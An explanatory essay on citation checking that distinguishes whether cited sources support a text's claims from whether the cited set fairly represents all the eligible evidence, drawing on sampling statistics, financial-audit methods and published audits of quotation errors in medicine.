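# Checking that citations are accurate and checking that they represent the literature

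## Two separate questions about a set of citations

Checking a citation usually means opening the source cited for a claim and seeing whether the source supports it. A text can do well on this check and still mislead its readers, because its author may have cited some of the relevant studies and left out others that found something different. Detecting such omissions takes an independent search for evidence, one that does not start from the text's own reference list.

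The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who studies genetic effects on children's language problems, describes an omission from her own talks in *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (2019). She used to cite three twin studies, all of which found that if one twin had a language disorder, the other was much more likely to have it when the pair were identical than when they were fraternal. This points to a strong genetic component. In 2005, Hayiou-Thomas, Oliver and Plomin published a twin study in which the second twin was seldom affected in either kind of pair. Bishop knew the study well and had collaborated with the researchers, but she left it out of her talks for a year or two. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review she was writing.

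Nothing in Bishop's account suggests that she misreported the three studies. A listener who looked them up would have found the results she described, but would have learned nothing about the fourth. She did not mean to hide it. She writes that she had formed a clear view on heritability and so had difficulty remembering results that disagreed with it. The omission still mattered, because the three studies agreed and so gave her no reason to look at how the affected children had been identified. When she finally went back to the 2005 study and compared how the studies had done this, she found a plausible explanation for the discrepancy.

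### Existence and fidelity

The existence check establishes whether a reference matches a real work, which has to be settled before a claim can be compared with its source. This check was rarely needed before language models. Authors got page numbers wrong or misreported findings, but the articles they cited were real, as Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview in the Chinese press. Topaz led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet*. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz began the work after a chatbot put an invented reference into one of his own commentaries. He missed it when he checked the references, but a journal editor queried it.

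*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, title or year. A reader can often correct the wrong details and find the real paper. Only references to nonexistent papers fail an existence check, and passing that check establishes little, because a real paper can contradict the sentence that cites it.

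Citation fidelity means that the citing text represents the cited source accurately. Medical researchers call a failure of fidelity a quotation error, where "quotation" includes paraphrase. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, follow the usual division into major and minor errors. An error is major when the source does not support the claim or contradicts it. For instance, one text stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error is an inaccuracy that does not invalidate the claim, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

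Many failures fall between those examples. In 1980 Porter and Jick published a short letter about opioid use among hospital inpatients. Later authors cited it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general. By 2017 the letter had more than 600 citations, and fewer than a fifth of the citing publications acknowledged the hospital setting. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) uses the letter to introduce an automated measure of citation fidelity. The software compares a sentence that reports a finding from a cited paper with the sentences in that paper that state results or conclusions, and scores the closest match from 1 (different claims) to 5 (the same claim). The study applied it to about 13 million pairs of sentences. This is far more than a person could check by hand, but each comparison is still between one citing sentence and one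 cited paper, so papers that the author did not cite are not considered.

### Representativeness

A set of citations is representative when it reflects the direction, strength and quality of all the eligible evidence. A source is eligible if it meets stated criteria for relevance to the question, whether or not the text cites it. For Bishop's talks, the criteria might be "twin studies of developmental language disorder", which would include the 2005 study along with the other three.

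Leaving studies out can reverse a conclusion even when the author reports every remaining study correctly. Bishop shows this with a worked example. Suppose that several experiments test for the same effect. Each has an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real and a 5% chance if it is not, and before any results come in the odds are even. A significant result is then 16 times as likely if the effect is real (0.80/0.05), and a null result is 4.75 times as likely if it is not (0.95/0.20). With three significant results and three null ones, the odds come to

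16³ / 4.75³ ≈ 38 to 1 in favour of the effect.

Now add four more null results:

16³ / 4.75⁷ ≈ 1 to 13, which is 13 to 1 against it.

Bishop built the example to show the harm done by leaving experiments unpublished. The arithmetic is the same if all ten are published and an author cites only six.

The six-study list also looks fair because it has three studies on each side, but the full evidence has three on one side and seven on the other. A representative text therefore need not give both sides equal space. When nearly all the sound evidence supports one side, a representative text gives the other little space, because an even split would misrepresent the field.

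Counting studies is not enough either, because some deserve more weight than others. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced citations for the claim that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is abnormally present in the muscle fibres of patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Four papers with original data supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory and did not count how many fibres were affected, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. A count of four against six therefore overstates the support for the claim, yet 94% of the citations to these ten papers went to the supportive four. Quality did not seem to guide citation in research on job strain and heart disease either. *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* found that the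 better studies in that field did not receive more citations, but the studies with higher risk estimates did. This comparison rests on only a handful of studies.

A text can represent the literature without citing all of it. Bishop remarks that there is far too much literature for even the most diligent scholar to read, and some journals cap the length of the reference list. A short text can meet the standard by citing a good summary of the field. In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche (2021) recommends this for reports of clinical trials, noting that when a full review of earlier trials is impractical, authors can often cite an existing systematic review of them.

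Cherry-picking is the most common name for failing this standard. It means citing sources because they favour a conclusion and leaving out comparable sources that do not, whether deliberately or not. Bishop's talks were cherry-picked in this sense, though she did not mean to mislead anyone.

A set of citations can have fidelity, representativeness, both, or neither. In the table's twin-study examples, Bishop's four studies count as all the eligible evidence.

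| Fidelity | Representativeness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | A talk reports all four twin studies correctly, including the one that disagrees. |
| Pass | Fail | A talk reports three twin studies correctly and omits the fourth. |
| Fail | Pass | A talk covers all four studies in proportion but misstates the number of twins in one. |
| Fail | Fail | A 2013 paper misreports a brain-scan study of autism and leaves out studies that found the opposite. |

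The 2013 paper is real, though Bishop doesn't name its authors. Its introduction cited one study for the claim that, according to MRI studies, autistic children have a smaller cerebellar vermis, a structure in the middle of the cerebellum. That study had found no difference in the vermis's absolute size, only that it was small relative to the rest of the cerebellum, which was larger than usual. Bishop learned this by reading the cited study, but she had to search for relevant research the paper had left out. A quick search turned up a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) of 16 MRI studies, of which five reported a larger cerebellum in autism and one reported a smaller one.

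Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues (2021), in *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies*, class both selective citation and citing a source for a fact it does not contain as "citation inaccuracies". But an author who rechecks every reference will catch an unsupported fact and may never come across an omitted study. Greenberg distinguishes "citation bias", which is ignoring papers that conflict with a claim, from "citation diversion", which is citing a paper while altering its meaning. His example of diversion is a study that found neither β amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and found the precursor in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.

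### Systematic reviews and citation bias

If judging representativeness means comparing citations with the eligible evidence, someone has to establish what that evidence is. The most developed method is the systematic review, which fixes its question, search and inclusion rules in advance and reports them so that others can repeat the work. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews on health care, sets out the method in a handbook. In the chapter *Starting a review*, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) explain that bias is the main problem with ad hoc searching and selection. Reviewers who already know the findings may let that knowledge shape the criteria, so they should write the criteria down in a protocol and, as far as possible, make judgements that do not depend on the studies' findings. They then try to find every study that fits, assess each for flaws that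 could distort its result, and draw conclusions from the whole set. At least two people independently judge which studies are eligible. A systematic review can still miss evidence, but readers can see how the reviewers searched for it.

Citation bias is the tendency to cite studies more often when their results are favourable. Unlike cherry-picking, which occurs within a single text, it is a pattern across many texts. Researchers detect it by collecting the studies on a question, sorting them by result and counting the citations each has received. A 2017 systematic review by Duyx and colleagues, which Gøtzsche summarises, pooled such research from across the sciences and found that articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as articles without them. Citation counts do not show why some studies are cited more than others. In one set of reviews of pneumococcal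 vaccines, authors cited the unfavourable trials about twice as often as the favourable ones, perhaps because the unfavourable trials were newer.

Citation bias is also distinct from publication bias, the failure to publish unwelcome results. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) could separate the two because drug companies must register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration if they intend to use them for approval. Of 105 antidepressant trials, the agency judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, compared with 25 of the others. Positive trials were also cited more, with 92 citations against 32 for negative ones. An independent search of journals can correct for citation bias but cannot find unpublished trials, which is why de Vries and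 colleagues needed the agency's files.

Bishop again applies the criticism to herself. She cites Greenberg's study because it matched her experience with the autism papers, and says she would "almost certainly not" have cited it if it had found no bias.

### Why readers seldom look for what is missing

When readers check citations at all, they mostly check fidelity. Ngatuvai and colleagues mention a survey in which only 4% of published scientists said they regularly check the citations in articles they read. Fidelity is the easier check because the text names the source and often links to it, so opening it may settle the matter in minutes. To check representativeness, the reader has to decide what would count as relevant, search for it beyond the text and weigh the results. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Cochrane handbook, that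 a full systematic review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol. A useful check can be much quicker, as Bishop's search on autism shows, but the reader must first suspect that something is missing. Checking the listed references will not raise that suspicion, however many the reader checks, because the missing study is not among them.

Baethge and Jergas recommend that editors, reviewers and readers spot-check quotations. They state that their work does not cover selective citation, which can bias a text without making any of it inaccurate. None of the 46 studies of quotation errors they pooled reported how often a needed citation was missing.

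Omission also attracts less blame. Bishop expects that most people would regard cherry-picking as fairly innocuous, partly because the author may have overlooked the omitted study, though she knew of no research that had tested this. An editor who finds a misquotation can point to the line and ask for a correction, but an editor who suspects a lopsided reference list has to name the missing studies and argue that they belong there.

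Someone rating an AI system's answer is in much the same position as Bishop's audience. The rater can open each link in the answer and mark whether it supports the sentence beside it. But if the system left out a study that disagrees, there is no link to open, and the rater will know about the study only if they already know the field or run a separate search.

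## What a sample drawn from the reference list can detect

Suppose a researcher writes a review of a school reading programme with 60 citations. Fifty are to background work on teaching, testing and statistics. The other ten are to studies that tested the programme, and pupils' reading improved in nine of these. There are 40 comparable studies of the programme in all, 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable, so the review cites 9 of the 20 favourable studies and 1 of the 20 unfavourable ones. We can use these numbers to calculate how likely a checker is to notice something wrong and how much weight each finding deserves.

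### Finding errors

To check fidelity, a reader can draw some of the 60 citations at random and open the source behind each. If a fraction p of the citations is wrong, a single draw lands on a correct one with probability 1 − p, and n draws all land on correct ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10% of the citations are wrong, checking 10 finds at least one error 65% of the time, and checking 30 finds one 96% of the time. A person checking one text doesn't know the error rate, p, beforehand, but audits of medical journals give an idea of it. The table gives the chance of finding at least one error for several values of p.

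| Share of citations that are wrong | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking a small sample of citations can show that a writer was careless, but it will probably miss rare errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a reviewer has to check 29 citations if 10% are wrong and 299 if 1% are.

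The formula assumes that the draws are random and independent. A checker who picks the citations that look doubtful may find an error sooner, but cannot use the result to estimate the error rate for the whole list. Independence is a reasonable approximation when the list is long. On a short list, the checker is slightly more likely to find an error than the formula predicts, because each correct citation checked raises the proportion of errors among the rest. If 6 of the review's 60 citations are wrong, a random check of 30 different ones has a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

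The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every error, which is optimistic. Baethge and Jergas point out that there is no gold standard for quotation errors and that identifying them always involves personal judgement. In the studies that measured agreement between two raters, kappa averaged 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If a checker recognises four errors in five, a true error rate of 10% becomes a detectable rate of 8%, and the chance of finding at least one error falls to 57% with 10 checks and 92% with 30.

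If the checker finds no errors, the error rate may still be well above zero. The usual upper limit is the error rate p at which a sample of n references would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30.

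If all 30 citations in a sample are correct, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%. One citation in eleven could therefore still be wrong. With a sample of 10 correct citations, the error rate could be as high as about 26%. These limits apply only to the list the sample came from.

### Why accurate citations are not evidence of balance

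The reference list is the sampling frame, the list from which a checker draws the sample. The reviewer left 19 unfavourable studies off it, so the checker cannot draw any of them, even by opening all 60 sources on the list.

Journalism has the same problem. Software can look for exaggeration in a news story by examining its wording, but *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) points out that this can't reveal missing facts. The paper therefore proposes comparing a story with other accounts of the same event, including those from outlets with a different political leaning.

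A clean sample might still be indirect evidence of balance, if writers who quote carefully also tend to select fairly. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the finding if the writer is selective, divided by its probability if the writer is balanced. Multiplying the odds that the writer is selective by this ratio gives the odds after the check. Suppose that a balanced writer and a cherry-picker both get 2% of their citations wrong. For either writer, the probability that thirty checks find no errors is 0.98³⁰, or 55%, so the ratio is 1. A reader who initially thought there was one chance in four that the writer was selective should still think so after finding 30 correct citations out of 30. More checks would not help, because the two probabilities would remain equal.

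A sample with no errors is evidence of a balanced writer if selective writers also misquote more often. Suppose selective writers get 10% of their citations wrong and balanced writers 5%. A sample of 30 citations then has a 4% chance of containing no errors if the writer is selective and a 21% chance if the writer is balanced, so a clean sample is about five times as likely from a balanced writer. The strength of this evidence depends on the gap between the two error rates, and with rates of 4% and 2%, a clean sample is less than twice as likely from a balanced writer.

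There is some reason to expect such a gap. Greenberg's network of 242 papers contained both omissions and misquotations, though not necessarily by the same authors. A more direct example comes from research on the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people behave differently when they know someone is observing them. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, collected 613 articles that cited one of three critiques of the effect. Only 40 of the articles rejected the effect, while 468 treated it as real, including 404 that cited the critique as though it supported the effect.

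A fidelity check can detect a slant in this literature, because anyone who opened the critique behind one of those 404 citations would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. The count is somewhat generous, since most of the articles only cited a critique while discussing how to avoid the effect, which Letrud and Hernes treated as implying support. They suspect that many authors had not read or understood the paper they cited.

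The slant is visible only because the authors cited the critiques. The 613 would not include an author who believed in the effect and cited no critique, or a reader who found a critique convincing and dropped the subject. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge this second group and say that, for all they know, it is the majority. Their sampling frame excludes it, just as the reviewer's reference list excludes the 19 unfavourable studies.

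A fidelity check can also reveal an omission by accident. A checker who opens a cited paper to confirm one sentence may find that it discusses contrary studies the review never mentions. In the example, the one unfavourable study on the list may well discuss others like it. This is a good reason to read more of a source than the check requires. But these leads are unreliable because they come from papers the reviewer chose. In a field where favourable studies mostly cite each other, a checker could follow references for a long time without finding an unfavourable one.

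### Tracing in two directions

Financial auditors have long dealt with both problems, because a company can record sales that never took place and can also leave out bills that it owes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, distinguishes "existence or occurrence", meaning that the recorded assets exist and the recorded transactions happened, from "completeness", meaning that the accounts include everything they should. Evidence can be relevant to only one of these, depending on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement or understatement.

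PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, explains that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and needs instead to select from "a source in which the omitted items are included". For example, the auditor can sample payments the company made after the period ended to look for unrecorded purchases, or shipping documents to look for unrecorded sales.

The same standard explains why a larger sample does not solve the problem. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample differs from the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, including the use of a procedure that does not suit the question, and it can remain even when the auditor examines every item. For example, the standard says that confirming the debts a company has recorded as owed to it cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded debts. (The PCAOB has amended the paragraph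 containing this example, effective 15 December 2026.) Checking all 60 citations removes the sampling risk from the fidelity check but does not reveal the omissions.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2025), which auditors use for federal agencies, describes the two tests as running in opposite directions. To test whether recorded expenses are real, the auditor selects entries from the ledger and looks for the invoices behind them. Starting with the invoices could miss a fictitious expense, since it may have no invoice. To test whether recorded revenue is complete, the auditor selects shipments from a shipping log and looks for them in the ledger. The two citation checks have the same structure.

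| Question | Select items from | Look for them in |
|---|---|---|
| Are the recorded expenses real? | The ledger | The invoices |
| Is any revenue missing? | The shipping log | The ledger |
| Do the cited sources support the claims? | The reference list | The sources |
| Are the cited studies a fair selection? | An independent list of eligible studies | The reference list |

The second test depends on how complete the outside source is. GAO describes the shipping log in its example as "believed to be reasonably complete". It also says that pulling items from file drawers is not valid for any kind of audit sample unless the auditor has established that the drawers contain everything. Someone checking the review of the reading programme likewise needs assurance that the list of 40 studies is complete.

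In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction affects at least two accounts, so testing one account can reveal a mistake in another. GAO allows auditors to save work this way, for example by testing whether revenue is complete and drawing some assurance from the result about the money customers owe. The checker lacks this advantage because a study that a reviewer leaves out has no corresponding entry elsewhere in the review.

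An omission is also less clearly a mistake in a review than in accounts, because a reviewer does not have to cite every study. Every sale belongs in the accounts, so a shipment that the auditor cannot trace to the ledger is a mistake unless someone can explain it.

### One omission and a difference in rates

Suppose the checker follows the auditors' method: obtains the list of 40 studies, draws five at random and looks for them in the review. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the five is an unfavourable study the review doesn't cite, so the test seems effective at detecting the reviewer's omissions.

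The test would catch a fair review almost as often. Suppose a second review cites ten of the same 40 studies, five from each side. It leaves out 15 unfavourable studies, and five random draws would include at least one of them 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.92, or about 1.05, so the finding should hardly change anyone's mind. Even a review slanted the other way, with one favourable study and nine unfavourable ones, leaves out 11 unfavourable studies, and the test would find at least one of them 82% of the time. Any short review of a large literature omits most of it, so a critic who names one missing study has shown very little about how the reviewer chose, although the study may be important enough to belong in the review for other reasons.

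The two reviews differ in their citation rates. The first cites 9 of 20 favourable studies (45%) and 1 of 20 unfavourable ones (5%). The second cites 5 of 20 from each side (25% and 25%). To judge how surprising the first pattern is, assume neutral selection, meaning that the reviewer's choice had nothing to do with the results, so that every possible set of ten studies was equally likely. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance of getting nine or ten favourable studies is then

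[C(20, 9) × C(20, 1) + C(20, 10)] / C(40, 10) = 3,543,956 / 847,660,528 ≈ 0.004.

This is a hypergeometric probability, and it covers only lists slanted towards the programme. A checker who would have been equally suspicious of the opposite slant should double it, to about 0.008.

The checker can calculate a likelihood ratio here too, but only by assuming how a selective reviewer behaves. Suppose a selective reviewer also cites ten studies, and the odds of including any favourable study are ten times those of including an unfavourable one. This reviewer would produce a list of nine favourable studies and one unfavourable study 39% of the time, against 0.4% for a neutral reviewer, which gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 100. If the odds are only three times as high for favourable studies, the ratio is still about 26. Both ratios are far above the 1.05 that the checker got from finding an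 omission.

None of this can be calculated from the review alone. A list of nine favourable studies and one unfavourable one looks very suspicious if the literature contains 20 of each, but it would exactly match a literature of 36 favourable studies and 4 unfavourable ones. If the literature contained 30 and 10, neutral selection would produce at least nine favourable studies out of ten about 20% of the time, and the checker would have no good reason to complain.

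By the same arithmetic, a speaker who chose three of the four twin studies at random would leave out the dissenting one a quarter of the time, so Dorothy Bishop's talks alone would not have been strong evidence of selective citation. With so few eligible studies, even a completely one-sided selection may be impossible to tell from a random one.

With 40 studies the test is stronger, but the figure of 0.004 still rests on assumptions that may fail. It assumes that the reviewer picks each study independently. Researchers often cite several papers from one laboratory together, so if the favourable studies come mostly from a few laboratories, a neutral reviewer will produce lopsided lists more often than the formula predicts. The figure can also mislead if someone checks many reviews and reports only the worst. Among 250 neutral reviews like this one, one on average would look at least this favourable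 to the programme. A low probability also doesn't show the cause. The search could have turned up one side more easily, or the two groups of studies could differ in something else, such as age or quality.

The word "comparable" in the example deals with that last possibility, and much depends on who decides what is comparable, and when. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) examine a similar problem in automated decisions. In their fictional example, a lender refuses a woman a loan and has to explain what would have changed the outcome. It tells her that she would have received the loan with a higher income and two more years in work. This is true, but she would also have received it if she had been a man. The lender had stated a preference for explanations that change the fewest details, so by its own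 rule it should have given her the second explanation.

The lender can hide its choice of explanation by picking the ranking rule afterwards. Hinns and colleagues describe a case with five possible explanations, in which the one that changes the fewest details involves gender. If the lender instead ranks the explanations by the total size of the changes, another standard method, one that leaves gender unchanged moves from third to first. An outsider who knows only the rule the lender disclosed would see nothing wrong.

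A reviewer can defend a lopsided list by deciding, after reading the results, that small or old studies do not count. A hostile checker can adjust the criteria until the list looks lopsided. The comparison of 45% with 5% is meaningful only if someone set the criteria without looking at which studies were favourable or which the reviewer had cited.

Hinns and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting cherry-picked explanations. In their experiments, the effect of cherry-picking on standard quality measures was often smaller than the ordinary variation between valid explanations, so the selected explanations looked statistically like any others. They recommend setting rules for producing explanations rather than trying to catch manipulation afterwards. Selective citation should be easier to detect, because the studies a reviewer omits are often in public databases, where a checker can find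 them without the reviewer's help.

### A cheaper comparison

A checker does not need all 40 studies to compare citation rates. A cheaper method is to draw ten favourable and ten unfavourable studies at random, without regard to whether the review cites them, and then look for all twenty in the reference list. Suppose that the review cites five of the ten favourable studies and none of the unfavourable ones. If results had no connection with citation, the five cited studies could be any five of the twenty, and the chance that all five would be favourable is

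C(10, 5) / C(20, 5) = 252 / 15,504 ≈ 0.016.

Four against none gives 0.043, and three against none gives 0.105, which is weak evidence. As before, these figures cover a slant in only one direction.

Taking ten studies from each side also works when the sides are unequal in size. If a literature has 150 favourable studies and 50 unfavourable ones, a representative review will cite about three favourable studies for every unfavourable one. But it will cite about the same share of each side, so the expected number of cited studies will be about the same in each group of ten.

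This reduces the number of studies the checker has to read, from forty to twenty in the example, and the reduction would be much larger in a literature of several hundred. Matching titles against a reference list takes seconds, but the checker has to read each study to decide whether it is comparable and which side it belongs to.

The smaller comparison, however, often misses a real slant. For the review of the reading programme, which cites 9 of 20 studies on one side and 1 of 20 on the other, it gives a probability below 0.05 only half the time. In the other half, the checker might find four cited studies on one side and one on the other, which would prove nothing. A striking difference in the small sample is worth reporting, but the absence of one does not show that the review is balanced.

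### Checking what a search has rejected

Both versions of the comparison depend on a list of eligible studies, and whoever compiled the list may have missed some. A checker who searches a database for studies of the reading programme might get 1,000 records, keep 40 and reject 960. The checker could test that decision by carefully reading a sample of the rejected records.

Lawyers who search large collections of documents for evidence sample the documents that nobody has reviewed to estimate what proportion are relevant. They call this proportion "elusion" (*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, 2021). A random sample of 2,399 documents estimates it to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and that sample size became so familiar in the field that it was built into one rule for when to stop reviewing.

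*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller sample in a study of French court decisions. The team was looking for hidden citations, passages in which a court applies an article of the Civil Code without naming it. A retrieval program first matched passages with the five articles closest in meaning, which left 40,566 candidate pairs after some filtering. OpenAI's o3 model then judged each pair, with instructions to answer no when in doubt, and accepted 4,206. Because a filter this strict could easily have rejected real examples, the team drew 100 rejected pairs, each involving a different article of the Code, and gave them to legal experts. One expert found no hidden citations and another thought there might be two. A third expert rejected both of those, leaving zero in 100. By the rule of three, the share of hidden citations among the rejected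 pairs is probably below about 3%.

The 3% is a share of the rejected pairs, not of all hidden citations. The model rejected 36,360 pairs, and 3% of those is about 1,100. Experts examined 1,015 of the 4,206 accepted pairs and found that 450 were real citations. At that rate, the accepted pairs would include about 1,860 real citations in total, though this estimate is rough because one member of the team chose the 1,015 pairs to cover as many articles as possible. If 3% of the rejected pairs were also real, the filter would have missed more than a third of the hidden citations. The true loss may be far smaller, or zero, but a sample of 100 pairs is too small to show that. Floro and colleagues themselves call the 3% an upper bound on the bias, not evidence that there is none.

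The bound also covers only pairs that the retrieval program had found, because the 100 sampled pairs came from those. If a court applied an article that was not among the five closest matches, the pair never reached the o3 model, so the experts could not have drawn it from the rejects. To find such cases, someone would have to start from the court decisions.

Similarly, if the checker reads 100 of the 960 rejected records and finds no eligible study, by the rule of three there could still be as many as about 29 among the 960, which is a lot compared with the 40 already on the list. To rule out even five missed studies with 95% confidence, the checker would have to read about 430 of the rejected records. Even reading all 960 would not reveal a study that the database search had failed to return.

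A comparison of citation rates does not require a complete list. If the search misses a third of the studies on each side, and is equally likely to miss cited and uncited ones, the rates should still come out near 45% and 5%, with somewhat more uncertainty. An incomplete list does more harm when the search misses cited and uncited studies at different rates. For example, a database that ranks results by citation count will show the well-known studies first. If the favourable studies are the well-known ones, a checker who stops after the first few pages may see few of the unfavourable studies that the reviewer left out.

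## Audits of whether cited sources say what is claimed

In 1985 De Lacey, Record and Wade checked 300 references in medical journals against their sources and found errors in 15% of them. Dozens of teams have since run similar audits, most of them within one medical specialty each, and several reviewers have pooled the results. The pooled error rates range from 14.5% to 25.4%, largely because the reviewers counted differently.

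### How an audit works

The choice of journals can have a large effect on an audit's result. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, reviewed 15 audits and found only one that had picked its journals at random. Two of the 15 covered orthopaedics and took their samples within about two years of each other, yet one found errors in 34% of quotations and the other in 18%. Two journals appeared in both samples, and the two teams' error rates for each were nearly the same, so much of the gap probably came from the other journals.

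Auditors usually draw references at random from the articles' reference lists, find the sentences that cite them and obtain the sources. Sometimes they cannot obtain a source, as happened with four of the 117 references in an audit of burns journals. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 audits and excluded untraceable references from the calculation, so a reference to a paper that does not exist would count neither as correct nor as an error.

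Ideally, two specialists then independently compare each claim with its source and settle disagreements by discussion, but only 15 of the 28 audits reported a second rater. The raters grade each error as major or minor. Mogull cites a paper stating that average blood lead levels in its human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure. Its source was a study of rats poisoned with lead, in which kidney failure persisted after blood lead had returned to normal. This is a major error because the source contradicts the claim. Another paper reported no association between retinol in the blood and later cancer, but its source had looked only at breast cancer. The raters graded this overgeneralisation as minor.

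Raters agree much less on minor errors. In an audit of surgical journals, the kappa for minor errors was 0.26, compared with the average of 0.73 for errors of all kinds. Some of the disagreement is about how literally to read a sentence. For example, an author might write that psychiatrists have long debated a question and cite two contributions to the debate, neither of which states that the debate has been long. Baethge accepted such citations in his own audit, but a stricter rater might not.

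Auditors also differ over secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper. Some count these as minor errors because the cited source doesn't contain the original evidence. Others record them separately or ignore them.

### Errors per reference and errors per quotation

An article often cites the same reference more than once. Suppose it lists 10 references and cites them 16 times, and 3 of those quotations are wrong. Dividing the errors by the number of references gives 30%, while dividing them by the number of quotations gives 19%. Most auditors have divided by references and called the result a percentage, although the errors are counted in quotations. One article in a dermatology audit cited a single reference 13 times, so such a "percentage" could in principle exceed 100.

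Mogull recalculated the error rate using quotations instead of references as the denominator. The 15 audits had found 804 errors among 3,337 references, or 0.241 errors per reference. Most of the auditors had not reported how many quotations they examined, so he estimated the total from four audits that had. Papers in those four cited each reference 1.66 times on average, which gave about 5,535 quotations across all 15 and an error rate of 14.5%. He also excluded secondary quotations where he could, and audits limited to a single journal or region, but the new denominator accounts for most of the difference from earlier reviews.

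Baethge and Jergas used a similar method in their 2025 update. The table compares the three reviews, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The 9.4% for Mogull is the 521 major errors in his data divided by his estimate of the number of quotations.

| Review | Audits | Denominator | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Jergas and Baethge | 28 | Mostly references | 25.4% (19.5–32.4) | 11.9% (8.4–16.6) |
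| 2017, Mogull | 15 | Quotations, partly estimated | 14.5% (10.5–18.6) | 9.4% |
| 2025, Baethge and Jergas | 46 | Quotations, partly estimated | 16.9% (14.1–20.0) | 8.0% (6.4–10.0) |

The 2025 figures, which cover 32,074 quotations, are the best current estimate for medicine. They look better than the 2015 figures because the denominator changed, so they don't show that authors have become more careful. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the 28 audits from 2015, the rate was 17.0%.

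They also looked for a trend directly, using quotations published between 1984 and 2022, and found almost none. The confidence interval is also consistent with a modest change, such as a fall from 17% to about 13% over ten years.

The adjusted rates may be somewhat too low. Auditors who count by reference often record one verdict per reference, however many times the article cites it. Dividing their errors by an estimated number of quotations counts every other quotation as correct, even if nobody checked it. In the 2025 review, the 22 audits with an estimated denominator had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24. The two groups may differ in other ways, but Baethge and Jergas also think their overall figure is more likely too low than too high.

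The average error rate is a poor guide to any particular journal. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new audit of the same kind could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Journals with a higher impact factor had slightly fewer errors, but the relationship was too weak to be useful. In an earlier audit of psychiatric papers, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the message of the paper that contained them and only 5% to be negligible.

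Error rates outside medicine look similar. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two audits. In one, 81.2% of 3,347 citations in eight psychology journals were accurate. In the other, a quarter of 250 citations in general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science* were wrong.

### Following a claim back to its origin

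An ordinary audit checks only the cited source. If an article states that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and cites a report that gives this figure, the raters will normally mark the quotation as correct, or at most call it a secondary quotation. They do not check where the report got the figure or whether anyone ever measured it.

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced this figure and the equally common claim that irrigation accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. They searched the full text of publications for either claim and noted which sources each document cited for it. They then checked those sources in the same way and ended up with 3,693 documents. If document A cited B and B cited C, they counted three citation paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C.

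Forty percent of the citation paths for the crop figure and 30% of those for the water figure ended in documents that did not contain the claim. About the same shares ended in documents that stated the figure but gave neither data nor a source. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contained original data.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain because about 11% of the paths ended in documents that the team could not obtain. The published figures may also count documents rather than paths, since the formula in the paper's methods section counts the documents that lead to a dead end. If so, a document with several chains of citations could count in more than one group, and adding the groups together would overstate the total.

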